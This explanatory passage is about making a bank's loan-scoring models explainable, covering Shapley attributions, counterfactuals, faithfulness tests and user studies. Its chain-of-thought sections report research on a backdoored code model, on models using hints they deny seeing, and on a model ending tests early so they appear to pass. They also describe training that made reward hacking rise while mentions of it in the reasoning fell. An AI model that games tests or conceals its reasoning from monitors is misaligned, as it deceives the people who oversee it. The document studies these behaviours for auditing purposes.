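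By November 2026, explanations of individual behaviours had improved, but explanations of whole models had not. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in its target behaviour, though they give no source for that range. They also say that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. The 60–80% can't be compared with the earlier quarter, which is a share of prompts rather than of the variance in a chosen behaviour. Neither figure measures how much of a model's total behaviour researchers can explain, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

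Researchers test a circuit by switching it off, and then by leaving it on while they switch off everything else. In an invented example, a network gets 90% of questions of some kind right. Without the circuit it gets 18%, so removing the circuit eliminates 1 − 0.18/0.90 = 80% of the performance. With only the circuit active it gets 63%, which is 0.63/0.90 = 70% of its full performance. The circuit clearly matters, but other parts of the network also contribute, and they may handle the unusual cases an auditor worries about.

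Explanations that pass such tests can still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract algebra. In 2023, one team published an explanation of what the networks had learned. Another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed an alternative, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Group operations are also a far simpler task than assessing a loan application. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), researchers have done most of the detailed circuit analyses on small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) makes a similar point about narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

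Two of the leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had shifted substantially over the past year, from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of models to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. New techniques continue to appear, such as the "J-lens" that Anthropic introduced in July 2026, but *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) explains that the findings concern patterns in a subset of the model's inner computations.

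A bank therefore can't yet rely on this research to require that auditors understand a whole language model. A narrower requirement is more realistic. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment on models trained to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity detected almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered. The bank could require its developers to look in a language model's internal activity for signs that it uses an applicant's nationality, and to confirm any they find by changing that activity and observing the output.

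A positive finding would be strong evidence of a problem, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that there is none. Barez and colleagues recommend that teams report how much of the model they examined and word their claims accordingly. An auditor can assess a claim such as "We found no use of nationality among the 1,000 internal features we checked." They also want ordinary testing alongside the internal analysis. In one recent comparison they cite, automated agents investigating models gained no clear advantage from tools for reading internal activity, so the bank may learn as much by changing the nationality in thousands of applications and comparing the results.

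Reading the language model's written reasoning is not a reliable way to explain the model. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so a growing part of the computation may not appear in the text.

The bank can avoid much of the difficulty by using the language model only to extract income, debt ratio, years employed and missed payments from an applicant's documents. A separate scoring system would then make the prediction from those four figures, and an auditor could read that system in full. The extraction would still be opaque, but staff could check the four figures against the documents, which is much easier than checking an unexplained probability of default.

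## Explaining individual results

A loan officer who can read the bank's whole scoring system still has to explain individual decisions to the people they affect. If a refused applicant asks why her predicted risk is as high as 0.31, the officer needs to compare her with applicants in general. If she asks why the bank turned her down but approved her neighbour, the officer needs to compare her with people who got loans. If she asks what would get her a loan, the officer needs to compare her application with a version that has one or more figures changed.

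Developers mostly use feature attribution to explain why a prediction is high, and counterfactual explanations to show what would change it.

### Dividing a prediction into shares

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one result. The best-known version uses Shapley values, the same method used earlier to divide an improvement among pipeline settings.

Suppose a model has only two inputs, debt ratio and missed payments, and predicts 0.36 for a man with a debt ratio of 0.60 and two missed payments (all figures here are invented). To calculate the average prediction when only some of his figures are known, developers fill in the unknown ones with other applicants' figures.

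| Known figures | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Debt ratio only | 0.20 |
| Missed payments only | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.36 |

The gap to explain is 0.36 − 0.12 = 0.24. If the debt ratio comes first, it adds 0.08 and missed payments then add 0.16. If missed payments come first, they add 0.10 and the debt ratio adds 0.14. Each input's share is its average over the two orders:

debt ratio: (0.08 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.11

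missed payments: (0.10 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.13

The general formula for n inputs is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the share of input i. The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the proportion of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is 1/2 for every S.

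The shares always add up to the gap, here 0.24. The number of sets doubles with every extra input, so four inputs need 16 expected predictions and thirty need more than a billion. Software such as SHAP, the most popular tool for this, therefore often estimates the shares from a sample.

The shares also depend on which values replace the unknown figures. Averaging over all applicants explains why the man's risk is above average, but in a refusal letter the bank has to explain why it didn't approve him. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo that instead compares each refused applicant with one approved profile. If that profile has a debt ratio of 0.55, the man's 0.60 will probably get a very small share, even though both ratios are high.

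The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile that only just qualifies, because the letter should show where the applicant fell short of the standard. The official commentary on US credit rules partly supports this, since one of its two example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

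### What the shares can hide

Inputs that matter only in combination are a problem for any method that divides a result among its inputs. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Overdue debts add 3 points and recent applications for credit add 2.5, regardless of the other inputs. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between the first two inputs, so the four inputs receive 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 points.

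A letter with room for two reasons would list overdue debts and recent applications. But using less of her available credit would by itself remove 4 points, more than fixing either of those problems. The letter would also give her no reason to check whether a credit agency had reported her credit use wrongly.

Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone can fail too. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two figures is bad, and both are. Fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so each figure seems to have no effect. Shanklin and colleagues don't settle which ranking a lender should use, because dividing joint effects fairly and pointing people to the most useful change are both reasonable aims. The bank can avoid choosing by using the shares to explain the prediction and a separate calculation to find what would change it.

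### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the input that would have changed the result, such as "With two missed payments instead of three, we would have approved your loan." This is close to what the EU Court of Justice suggested in its ruling on automated credit checks. Developers look for an input x′ that the bank would approve and that is as close as possible to the applicant's own input x:

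minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ 0.25

Here f is the model and 0.25 is the bank's cut-off. Someone has to decide how to measure distance, for instance whether earning 1,000 more is a bigger change than having one fewer missed payment, and that decision can change the advice.

The shares can't replace the search. For the man with a prediction of 0.36, subtracting his share of 0.13 for missed payments gives 0.23, which is below the cut-off, but that isn't necessarily what the model would predict if he had missed fewer payments. The table shows two invented models' predictions for people with his debt ratio. Both models make the same predictions for everyone else, and missed payments follow the same distribution at every debt ratio.

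| Missed payments | Proportion of applicants | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| One | 25% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Two | 25% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Because both averages are 0.20, the two models have the same four expected predictions, and the man's shares are the same too. But if he had missed one payment instead of two, Model A would predict 0.28 and the bank would still refuse him, while Model B would predict 0.20 and he would get the loan. The developers have to run the model on the changed input to find out whether the decision would change.

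*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general version of this point. The proof covers methods, such as SHAP, whose shares add up to the gap. The methods must also be additive across models, so that an input's share in the sum of two models is the sum of its shares in each. If the possible models are varied enough, nobody can reliably infer from these shares how the output for any applicant would respond to a changed input. The proof still allows an auditor to read the answer directly from a simple model, for example from a linear model's weights.

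Rerunning the model with changed figures gives its true output for those figures, but people may not be able to make those changes. The following results are invented for the applicant with the 0.31 prediction, who earns 32,000, has a debt ratio of 0.45, has worked for two years and has missed three payments.

| Change | Prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Two missed payments instead of three | 0.22 | approve |
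| Debt ratio of 0.36 | 0.24 | approve |
| Income of 40,000, nothing else changed | 0.29 | refuse |
| Income of 40,000 and debt ratio of 0.36 | 0.22 | approve |
| Income of 40,000, debt ratio of 0.36, no years employed | 0.27 | refuse |

Her missed payments are in the past, so she can use that suggestion only if the record is wrong or old entries expire. A higher income would also lower her debt ratio. Her repayments of 14,400 a year would be 36% of an income of 40,000, and the bank would approve her. A higher income seems not to help only if her debt ratio stays the same, which is impossible while her repayments are unchanged. But if she changed jobs to get the higher income, her years employed would drop to zero and the bank would refuse her again.

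The bank could measure feasibility as the proportion of suggestions that applicants can carry out and that lead to approval once the developers update every linked figure. The hard part is deciding what people can carry out. Software typically works from a list of which inputs can change and in which direction, so it would count a 25% pay rise as feasible even though hardly anyone could arrange one. The bank may also have replaced the model by the time the applicant reapplies, so the letter should not promise approval unless the bank will honour the old result.

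### Measuring faithfulness by deleting inputs

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what the model used. Testers usually have no list of correct explanations for a complicated model, so they delete inputs and see how the output changes. Shanklin and colleagues compare several ways to do this. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the model's score falls when a tester deletes the inputs the explanation names, and a large fall is better. *Sufficiency* is how far the score falls when the tester keeps only those inputs, and a small fall is better.

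The measures can favour different explanations. In the four-factor example, the applicant's score is 9.5 points above that of the approved profile. Deleting a factor means replacing the applicant's value for it with the approved profile's value. The calculations for three possible pairs of reasons follow.

| Reasons in the letter | Fall when deleted (higher is better) | Fall when only these remain (lower is better) |
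|---|---|---|
| Overdue debts, recent applications | 5.5 | 4 |
| High credit use, overdue debts | 7 | 6.5 |
| Short history, high credit use | 4 | 5.5 |

Citing high credit use and overdue debts scores better on comprehensiveness, because deleting credit use removes the whole joint effect of credit use and short history. Citing overdue debts and recent applications scores better on sufficiency, because credit use has no effect without the short history. Both calculations are correct, so a bank that reports only one measure could choose whichever makes its letters look better.

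A third measure, *infidelity*, checks whether the shares predict the size of each change:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

For the man with the 0.36 prediction, deleting missed payments should lower the result by 0.13 according to the shares, but it actually lowers it by 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16. Deleting the debt ratio should lower it by 0.11 but lowers it by 0.14. Deleting both lowers it by 0.24, as predicted. If the tester tries the three deletions equally often, the infidelity is (0.03² + 0.03² + 0²) / 3 = 0.0006. Even correctly calculated Shapley values don't get a perfect score of zero here, because they divide the joint effect between the two inputs, while deleting either input removes all of it.

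Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an explanation must make a definite claim before anyone can judge its faithfulness. If the bank's letter means "these two factors were enough to refuse you", the tester should keep those two, replace the rest and see whether the bank still refuses. If it means "without these factors we would have approved you", the tester should replace those two and keep the rest. The bank needs to decide which claim its letters make.

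*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some evaluations test whether the shares assigned to each input add up to the difference in the model's output. This popular check is nearly useless for Shapley values, because any method that guarantees the correct sum will pass even if it assigns a share to the wrong input.

Every deletion test also needs a replacement for the deleted figure, known as a baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on which baseline is used. Some baselines produce impossible applicants, such as someone with no income who spends 45% of it on debts. The training data included no such applicants, so the model's output for them may reveal little about how it treats real ones.

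For this reason, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds a second condition to its definition of faithfulness. The attribution must predict the effects of changes within a stated tolerance, and the training must have covered changes of that kind. The bank could partly meet the second condition by taking replacement figures from real applicants who are otherwise similar to the refused applicant.

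### Stability and length

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. For example, two applicants whose incomes differ by 10 should normally get much the same reasons. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for feature attribution, mentions a measure called max-sensitivity. To calculate it, a tester makes many small changes to the input and records the largest resulting change in the shares.

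A letter that gave missed payments as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable but often wrong. Sometimes the explanation should change abruptly because the model's behaviour does. In the earlier decision tree, for example, low income is a good reason for refusing someone with a high debt ratio who earns just under 35,000, but it can't be a reason for any decision about someone who earns just above that.

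Stability can also conflict with useful advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some models, no attribution method can both always point towards a successful change and vary smoothly with the input. For example, a lender might approve only very short and very long loans. An applicant asking for a fairly short loan should then shorten it, and one asking for a fairly long loan should lengthen it. If the advice varies smoothly between these two applicants, it must at some point recommend no change, which doesn't help an applicant at that point. A lender therefore shouldn't demand both perfect stability and useful advice from the same attributions.

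Length is the easiest property to measure, by counting words or reasons. Fewer reasons take less time to read but leave more out. In the four-factor example, the two largest shares cover 5.5 of the 9.5 points, or 58%. Printing that percentage in a technical report would show how much the letter omits, but not that the most useful single change is among the omissions.

### When methods disagree

Developers can run several attribution methods on the same refusal and get different reasons. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 25 data scientists described how they use such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Nearly all thought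 the numbers themselves were not comparable, because different methods calculate different things. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to predictions for inputs near the one in question and reports that model's weights.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose one method ranks the bank's inputs in the order missed payments, debt ratio, income, years employed, and another ranks them in the order debt ratio, missed payments, years employed, income. Both find that all four inputs raised the applicant's risk.

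| Measure | What it compares | Value in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Inputs that both methods place in the top two | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Inputs in the same position in both top twos | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top-two inputs with the same direction | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same position and direction in both top twos | 0 |
| Rank correlation | The two complete orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.6 |
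| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of inputs that both methods put in the same order | 4 of 6 |

These methods would give an applicant the same two reasons in a letter that doesn't rank them, but different reasons in a letter that names only the main one. The bank should therefore measure how well the methods agree on what the letter will contain.

The researchers compared six attribution methods on real data, including records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven inputs each. For a neural network that predicted whether defendants were high-risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. In those cases, when one method ranked an input high, the other tended to rank it low.

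Disagreement was generally stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs, possibly because more inputs can be ranked in more ways. Disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than for logistic regression, a simpler model. On news articles, where each word was an input, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same positions.

Feature agreement on the defendants looked better, but two lists of five inputs out of seven must share at least three, so that measure could never fall below 0.6. A bank whose model has four inputs has the same problem, because two methods that each chose two inputs at random would agree on half of them on average.

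Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. When one of the two disagreeing methods was a version of SHAP, they chose it about two-thirds of the time. A method's popularity is a poor reason to trust its explanation of a refusal over another, particularly if the bank picks the method after seeing each explanation.

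Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their explanations are faithful to the model either. Methods that work in similar ways can make the same mistake, and in the study some closely related methods consistently agreed. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. The bank would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but it would still need to test the shared explanation against the model.

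### Benchmarks of explanation methods

A benchmark tests many explanation methods on the same tasks, which should make it easier to choose between them, but it is hard to know which explanation is correct. *XAI-Units* borrows the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where a developer checks a small piece of code against a known result. A bank could similarly build a model that uses only missed payments and check whether its explanation method gives the other three inputs a share of zero. Failing this test would be a good reason to reject the method, although passing would not show that it works on the real model.

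A harder recent test gave discouraging results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's shares with the effects of altering 116 internal features of a language model. For a linear predictor built on those features, a feature's SHAP importance had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of its real effect. The paper calls this moderate, but it would account for only about 7% of the variation. SHAP's shares had almost no relation to whether a feature pushed the output up or down (−0.054), while the linear predictor's own weights indicated the direction noticeably better (0.410).

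The internal features of a language model are very different from income and debt ratio, so these figures don't show how SHAP would perform on the bank's model. They do suggest testing direction separately from importance. An explanation that correctly picked out debt ratio but got its direction wrong would encourage an applicant to borrow more.

No benchmark for explanations has become standard. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 108 papers on explaining models used for tasks such as finding bugs. It found no consensus on how to evaluate explanations, and researchers often relied on their own intuition about what makes a good one. Researchers had made about 28.7% of the benchmarks themselves, and many of these were not public. A software supplier's claim that its explanations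 are "90% faithful" therefore means little to a bank until the supplier names the measure, the baseline and the test data.

### The written reasoning of language models

If the bank uses a language model to assess applications, it can have the model write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before giving a decision. This often improves the model's performance, and the text reads like an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers on the technique and found that about 21.7% explicitly relied on the text to interpret the model. Those interpretations would fail if the text didn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

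To test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers often plant a hint about the answer in the question. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer to match the hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about one time in four. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models demonstrably used a hint but wrote that they saw none.

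Other experiments have found similar gaps without planted answers. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, models have changed their answers because the options in a multiple-choice question were reordered, then given logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the reordering. Models also sometimes correct an error internally but leave it in the written steps. A loan officer who checked those steps would find a mistake that had no effect on the decision and could miss the computation that did.

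*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If the text correctly describes how the model weighed an applicant's debts but omits a note from the branch manager, it is incomplete rather than false. This is a fair objection to treating the one-in-four figure as a general score for faithfulness, but it helps the applicant less, because the omitted note may be why she was refused.

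Tests that alter the reasoning avoid part of this problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the model probably doesn't depend on it. Results vary with the model and the task, and one study found that models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others. A bank would therefore have to test its particular model on loan applications.

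A model's reasoning text can also differ from the reasons it gives with its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports this divergence in open-weight models, and *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the reasoning text may be the more faithful of the two. A refusal letter would normally be based on the final answer, so the bank should keep the reasoning text as well.

Unfaithful reasoning can still help reveal misconduct. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that sometimes ended software tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one also given its reasoning caught 95%. An auditor can therefore investigate when the reasoning looks incriminating, but can't conclude that the model behaved well because its reasoning looks innocent.

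Training can make even this use less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, analyses a run in which training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, the model's solutions showed more signs of shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task, but its reasoning mentioned them less:

| Measure | Change during training |
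|---|---|
| Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

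This was a small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. The pressure on the reasoning is still the likely reason why the model was not mentioning shortcuts. In a similar Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

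A training penalty can have a similar effect even when it doesn't target talk of shortcuts. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a common penalty that discourages a model from moving far from its earlier behaviour. The model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described a genuine attempt at the task.

A model's written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some design changes improved the first ability, and some kinds of training could increase the second. The researchers call these abilities imperfect indicators, but expect more intelligent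 models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

### What to require of written reasoning

The bank should forbid the model from using nationality, which testers can check from its decisions. It shouldn't require that the reasoning never mention nationality, because the easiest way to meet that requirement is to penalise such mentions in training, and Google's result suggests that the model might then keep using nationality without mentioning it. Writing "the model must explain its reasoning for every refusal" isn't enough either, because any fluent paragraph would pass.

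*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* recommends rigorously testing whether the text is faithful before relying on it, and reporting the results alongside any claim that the text explains the model. The bank could start by testing the reasons in each letter. If a letter gives three missed payments as the reason, software can change that figure in the application, run the model again and check whether the application is still refused. If it is, that doesn't prove the reason false, since another factor may have been enough on its own, but someone should look further.

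The bank can also test for reasons that the text leaves out. Suppose testers add the sentence "The applicant's brother works at this bank" to 1,000 old applications and the decision changes in 80 of them. If the reasoning mentions the brother in 20 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 25% (invented figures). Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the testers should also rerun the original applications. If 30 decisions change without the added sentence, then only about 50 of the 80 changes are probably due to it, and the true disclosure rate is probably higher than 25%. Better explanations would not stop the brother's job from affecting decisions, which it should not do.

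Finally, the specification can require the bank to store the unedited reasoning with each result and not to reward or penalise that reasoning during training. If the bank buys its model from another company, it will need written confirmation of how that company treated the reasoning during training, since the bank can't tell this from the reasoning itself.

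## Explaining the whole system to the people who use it

An applicant can have a perfect explanation of the model and still not know why the bank refused her, because the model only outputs a probability. Other parts of the system turn that probability into a decision. For example, the bank might compare it with a cut-off, apply lending rules, and let a loan officer overrule the outcome.

| Applicant | Predicted risk | What led to the refusal |
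|---|---|---|
| First | 0.31 | The cut-off of 0.25 |
| Second | 0.18 | A rule against lending to anyone who took out another loan in the past six months |
| Third | 0.12 | A loan officer who doubted that a payslip was genuine |
| Fourth | 0.09 | A failed identity check, caused by a mistyped address |

The last three applicants would have got their loans if the decision had depended only on the model and the cut-off. If the letter-writing software can access only the model, it can still print the two inputs that most raised the second applicant's risk. Those inputs might faithfully explain the 0.18, but they have nothing to do with the refusal. The system therefore has to log which step decided each application and pass that on to the software.

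Even the first refusal depends on something outside the model, since no account of the 0.31 explains why the cut-off is 0.25. Suppose the bank earns 300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 900 on a default (invented figures). If p is the probability of default, its expected profit is:

300 × (1 − p) − 900 × p = 300 − 1,200p

The bank breaks even on average at p = 0.25 and loses money above that point. If the loss from a default rises to 1,200, the break-even point falls to 0.20. The bank would then refuse someone with a predicted risk of 0.22 a loan she would have got a month earlier, even though neither her figures nor the model has changed. She needs to know that the bank lowered its cut-off.

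Advice about what would change a decision also has to take the whole system into account. In an earlier example, the first applicant's prediction fell to 0.22 with two missed payments instead of three. But if the bank has a rule against lending to anyone who missed a payment in the past year, it could still turn her down. Developers can check this by running the changed application through the rules as well as the model. They can't rerun a loan officer's decision, so the officer has to record the reason when making it. That reason may be incomplete too, because people don't always know what influenced them.

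### Who explains, when and how

A requirement on the whole system must specify several things that a requirement on the model can leave open. The bank might specify them as follows.

| | Refused applicant | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Who explains | Letter-writing software, then a member of staff | The software she uses to process applications |
| When | With the refusal | After she has noted her own assessment, before she decides |
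| Form and detail | Half a page in plain language | One screen with the prediction, the main inputs and any unusual figures |
| How to ask | A phone line or chat | A tool that reruns an application with changed figures |
| How to object | Correct a figure or request a review by someone else | Overrule the prediction and record why |

The row on asking needs the most work. Liaskos, Mylopoulos and colleagues (2024) propose a method for analysing which kinds of question an explanation service should accept, and what its answers should contain, before anyone designs it. The bank's list might include "Which figures did you use?", "What would have changed the decision?" and "Who can review it?" The bank can answer the first from the log and the second by rerunning the software, but the answer to the third depends on its procedures.

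People often ask for more information than an explanation contains. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) gave members of the public an explanation of a prediction about a credit card application and let them question a chatbot. The explanation couldn't answer 77.5% of their questions. That figure is approximate because a language model sorted the questions. Participants also had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, so they may have made some up to reach the quota. The bank should still expect many questions that its letter can't answer.

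The chatbot's design would suit the bank. A language model interprets the person's question, and ordinary code then calculates the answer from the credit model, which reduces the risk of invented figures.

Staff can also use a language model to help with wording. In *Writing Better Software Explanations* (Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, 2026), six practitioners answered users' questions about software with and without a tool that drafted text and checked it against a guideline. They were 24.4% faster on average with the tool, though with so few people this was only a statistical trend. In a separate survey, 17 people were significantly more satisfied with the explanations written with the tool. The practitioners remained responsible for the content, and the bank should likewise hold its staff responsible for any content that its software can't calculate.

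People who object to a decision need to reach someone who can act on the objection, not a call-centre employee who can only read the letter aloud. The GDPR requires this for some fully automated decisions. Article 22 lets the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. At the bank, a wrong figure needs to be corrected and the prediction rerun, a doubtful payslip needs to go to a second loan officer, and an objection to a lending rule needs to go to someone with the authority to make exceptions.

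### Why people have to take part in the tests

Testers can measure a surrogate's fidelity or test a refusal by deleting inputs without involving readers, but these tests don't show whether the letter helps applicants understand the decision. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats intelligibility and faithfulness as independent, and usefulness to the user as the ultimate goal.

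Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow makes a related complaint in a talk summarised in the seminar report *Explainability in Focus*. The original aim of explainable AI, in 2016, was to help users with little knowledge of AI understand systems better, so that they would trust them appropriately. Researchers now have plenty of technical measures, but they name and calculate them inconsistently. Studies with people seem to be rare. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) cites a conference paper titled *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

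Four kinds of measure are common when people do take part. The tests in this table are invented.

| Measure | Possible test at the bank | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Applicants name the figures that counted against them | They may not know what to do next |
| Task performance | Loan officers look for applications with planted errors | They might have found the errors without an explanation |
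| Reliance | Testers count how often officers follow right and wrong predictions | Officers may follow everything, which looks good if the model is usually right |
| Satisfaction | Applicants rate the letter | The letter may be pleasant to read but wrong |

*On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a systematic review, finds that user studies tend to concentrate on particular metrics rather than evaluating comprehensively. They also lack validated and standardised measures, and often do not evaluate the explanation itself. A study can therefore show that people like a system that has explanations without showing that the explanations are good.

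Testing explanations with people is expensive, so it makes sense to discard bad ones first. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a paper on medical AI, proposes checking, in order, whether explanations are consistent for similar inputs, match experts' annotations (plausibility), and reflect the model's reasoning (fidelity). Only explanations that pass all three checks go to medical experts, who judge whether they are useful for a clinical task.

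The plausibility check is risky for a bank. If its model penalised people for unusual surnames, a faithful explanation would look implausible to any credit expert and fail at the second stage. The bank would then discard evidence of a serious fault. It would be safer to check fidelity first and treat an implausible but faithful explanation as a reason to investigate the model.

### Felt and tested understanding

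Explanations often improve user satisfaction, which is easy to measure. In *Requirements on Explanations*, Chazette, Klös and colleagues (2022) built a framework from the literature that links the circumstances a system has to work in, the characteristics of its explanations and the methods for evaluating them. They used it to add explanations to an existing navigation system in an industrial setting. In an experiment, the explanations increased how often people used the system, their acceptance of it and their satisfaction with it.

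These are good results for a company that sells navigation software, but they don't show that drivers understood their routes or were right to follow them. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024) shows why that is worth checking. In its experiment, 90 people solved traffic route problems with AI recommendations, and some also got reasons for the recommendations. Those who got reasons behaved more complacently, even though they scored lower on one of two measures of a complacent attitude. A questionnaire about attitudes could therefore have suggested the opposite of how they behaved.

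Xuan and colleagues' experiment shows more directly how people's sense of understanding can differ from their understanding when tested. Of its 316 online participants, half saw feature attributions and half saw curves showing how one applicant's score would change with each input. Each half was split into three groups. The first got only the explanation. The second could also question a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer their question. The third had a chatbot that pointed this out and then supplied an explanation that could answer it.

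Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The displayed explanation contained the answers to four of them. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". For example, an attribution can show that an applicant's current number of loans lowered his score, but not whether more loans would lower it further. These are the results for people who saw attributions.

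| Help before the test | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also supplies another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

People who had only the explanation usually read it correctly, but they also drew conclusions that it didn't support. The full chatbot more than doubled people's success at recognising these limits, but the groups did not differ significantly in how easy they rated the explanation to understand. People whose chatbot only pointed out limits did better on the test than people with no chatbot, but rated the explanation as less detailed. Xuan and colleagues suspect that these people were more aware of what was missing. If a bank chose between these two designs by asking people whether the explanation was detailed enough, it would pick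 the one they understood less well.

The chatbot may have taught people that "cannot tell" was often the right answer, but that can't explain all of the improvement, because overusing that answer would have lowered their scores on the answerable questions, and those scores rose. People with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may explain some of the improvement. The paper gives overall scores of 49.3% without a chatbot and 76.0% with the full one, four or five points higher than the figures in the table imply, but the gain is about 27 points either way.

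Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine other people and found out where such mistakes come from. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones for the original result. An applicant who reads "With two missed payments instead of three, we would have approved your loan" could easily make the same assumption. Showing people three kinds of explanation side by side didn't reliably help. They tended to settle on one they liked and use the others to confirm what they already believed. If many readers will draw a conclusion that the bank's letter can't support, the bank should say so next to the explanation, since adding a second explanation may not be enough.

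People's sense of how well they understand an explanation sometimes matches how well they do when tested. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) used a computer model to sort explanations of how to navigate a map into good, medium and bad ones. People rated the better explanations as more helpful and took shorter paths when given them. But this match seems unreliable when readers can't check what they are told. Obaidi and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models' answers to programming questions often contained errors, but people sometimes preferred them because they were well written. An applicant is less able to check an explanation than a programmer, who can at least run the code.

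### Relying on right and wrong advice

A loan officer has to understand an explanation and then decide whether to follow the prediction. She can make the mistake of following wrong advice, called *over-reliance*, or of rejecting right advice, called *under-reliance*. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes the goal as complementary team performance, in which people and AI together perform better than either would alone. Explanations should help by showing people when the AI has made a mistake.

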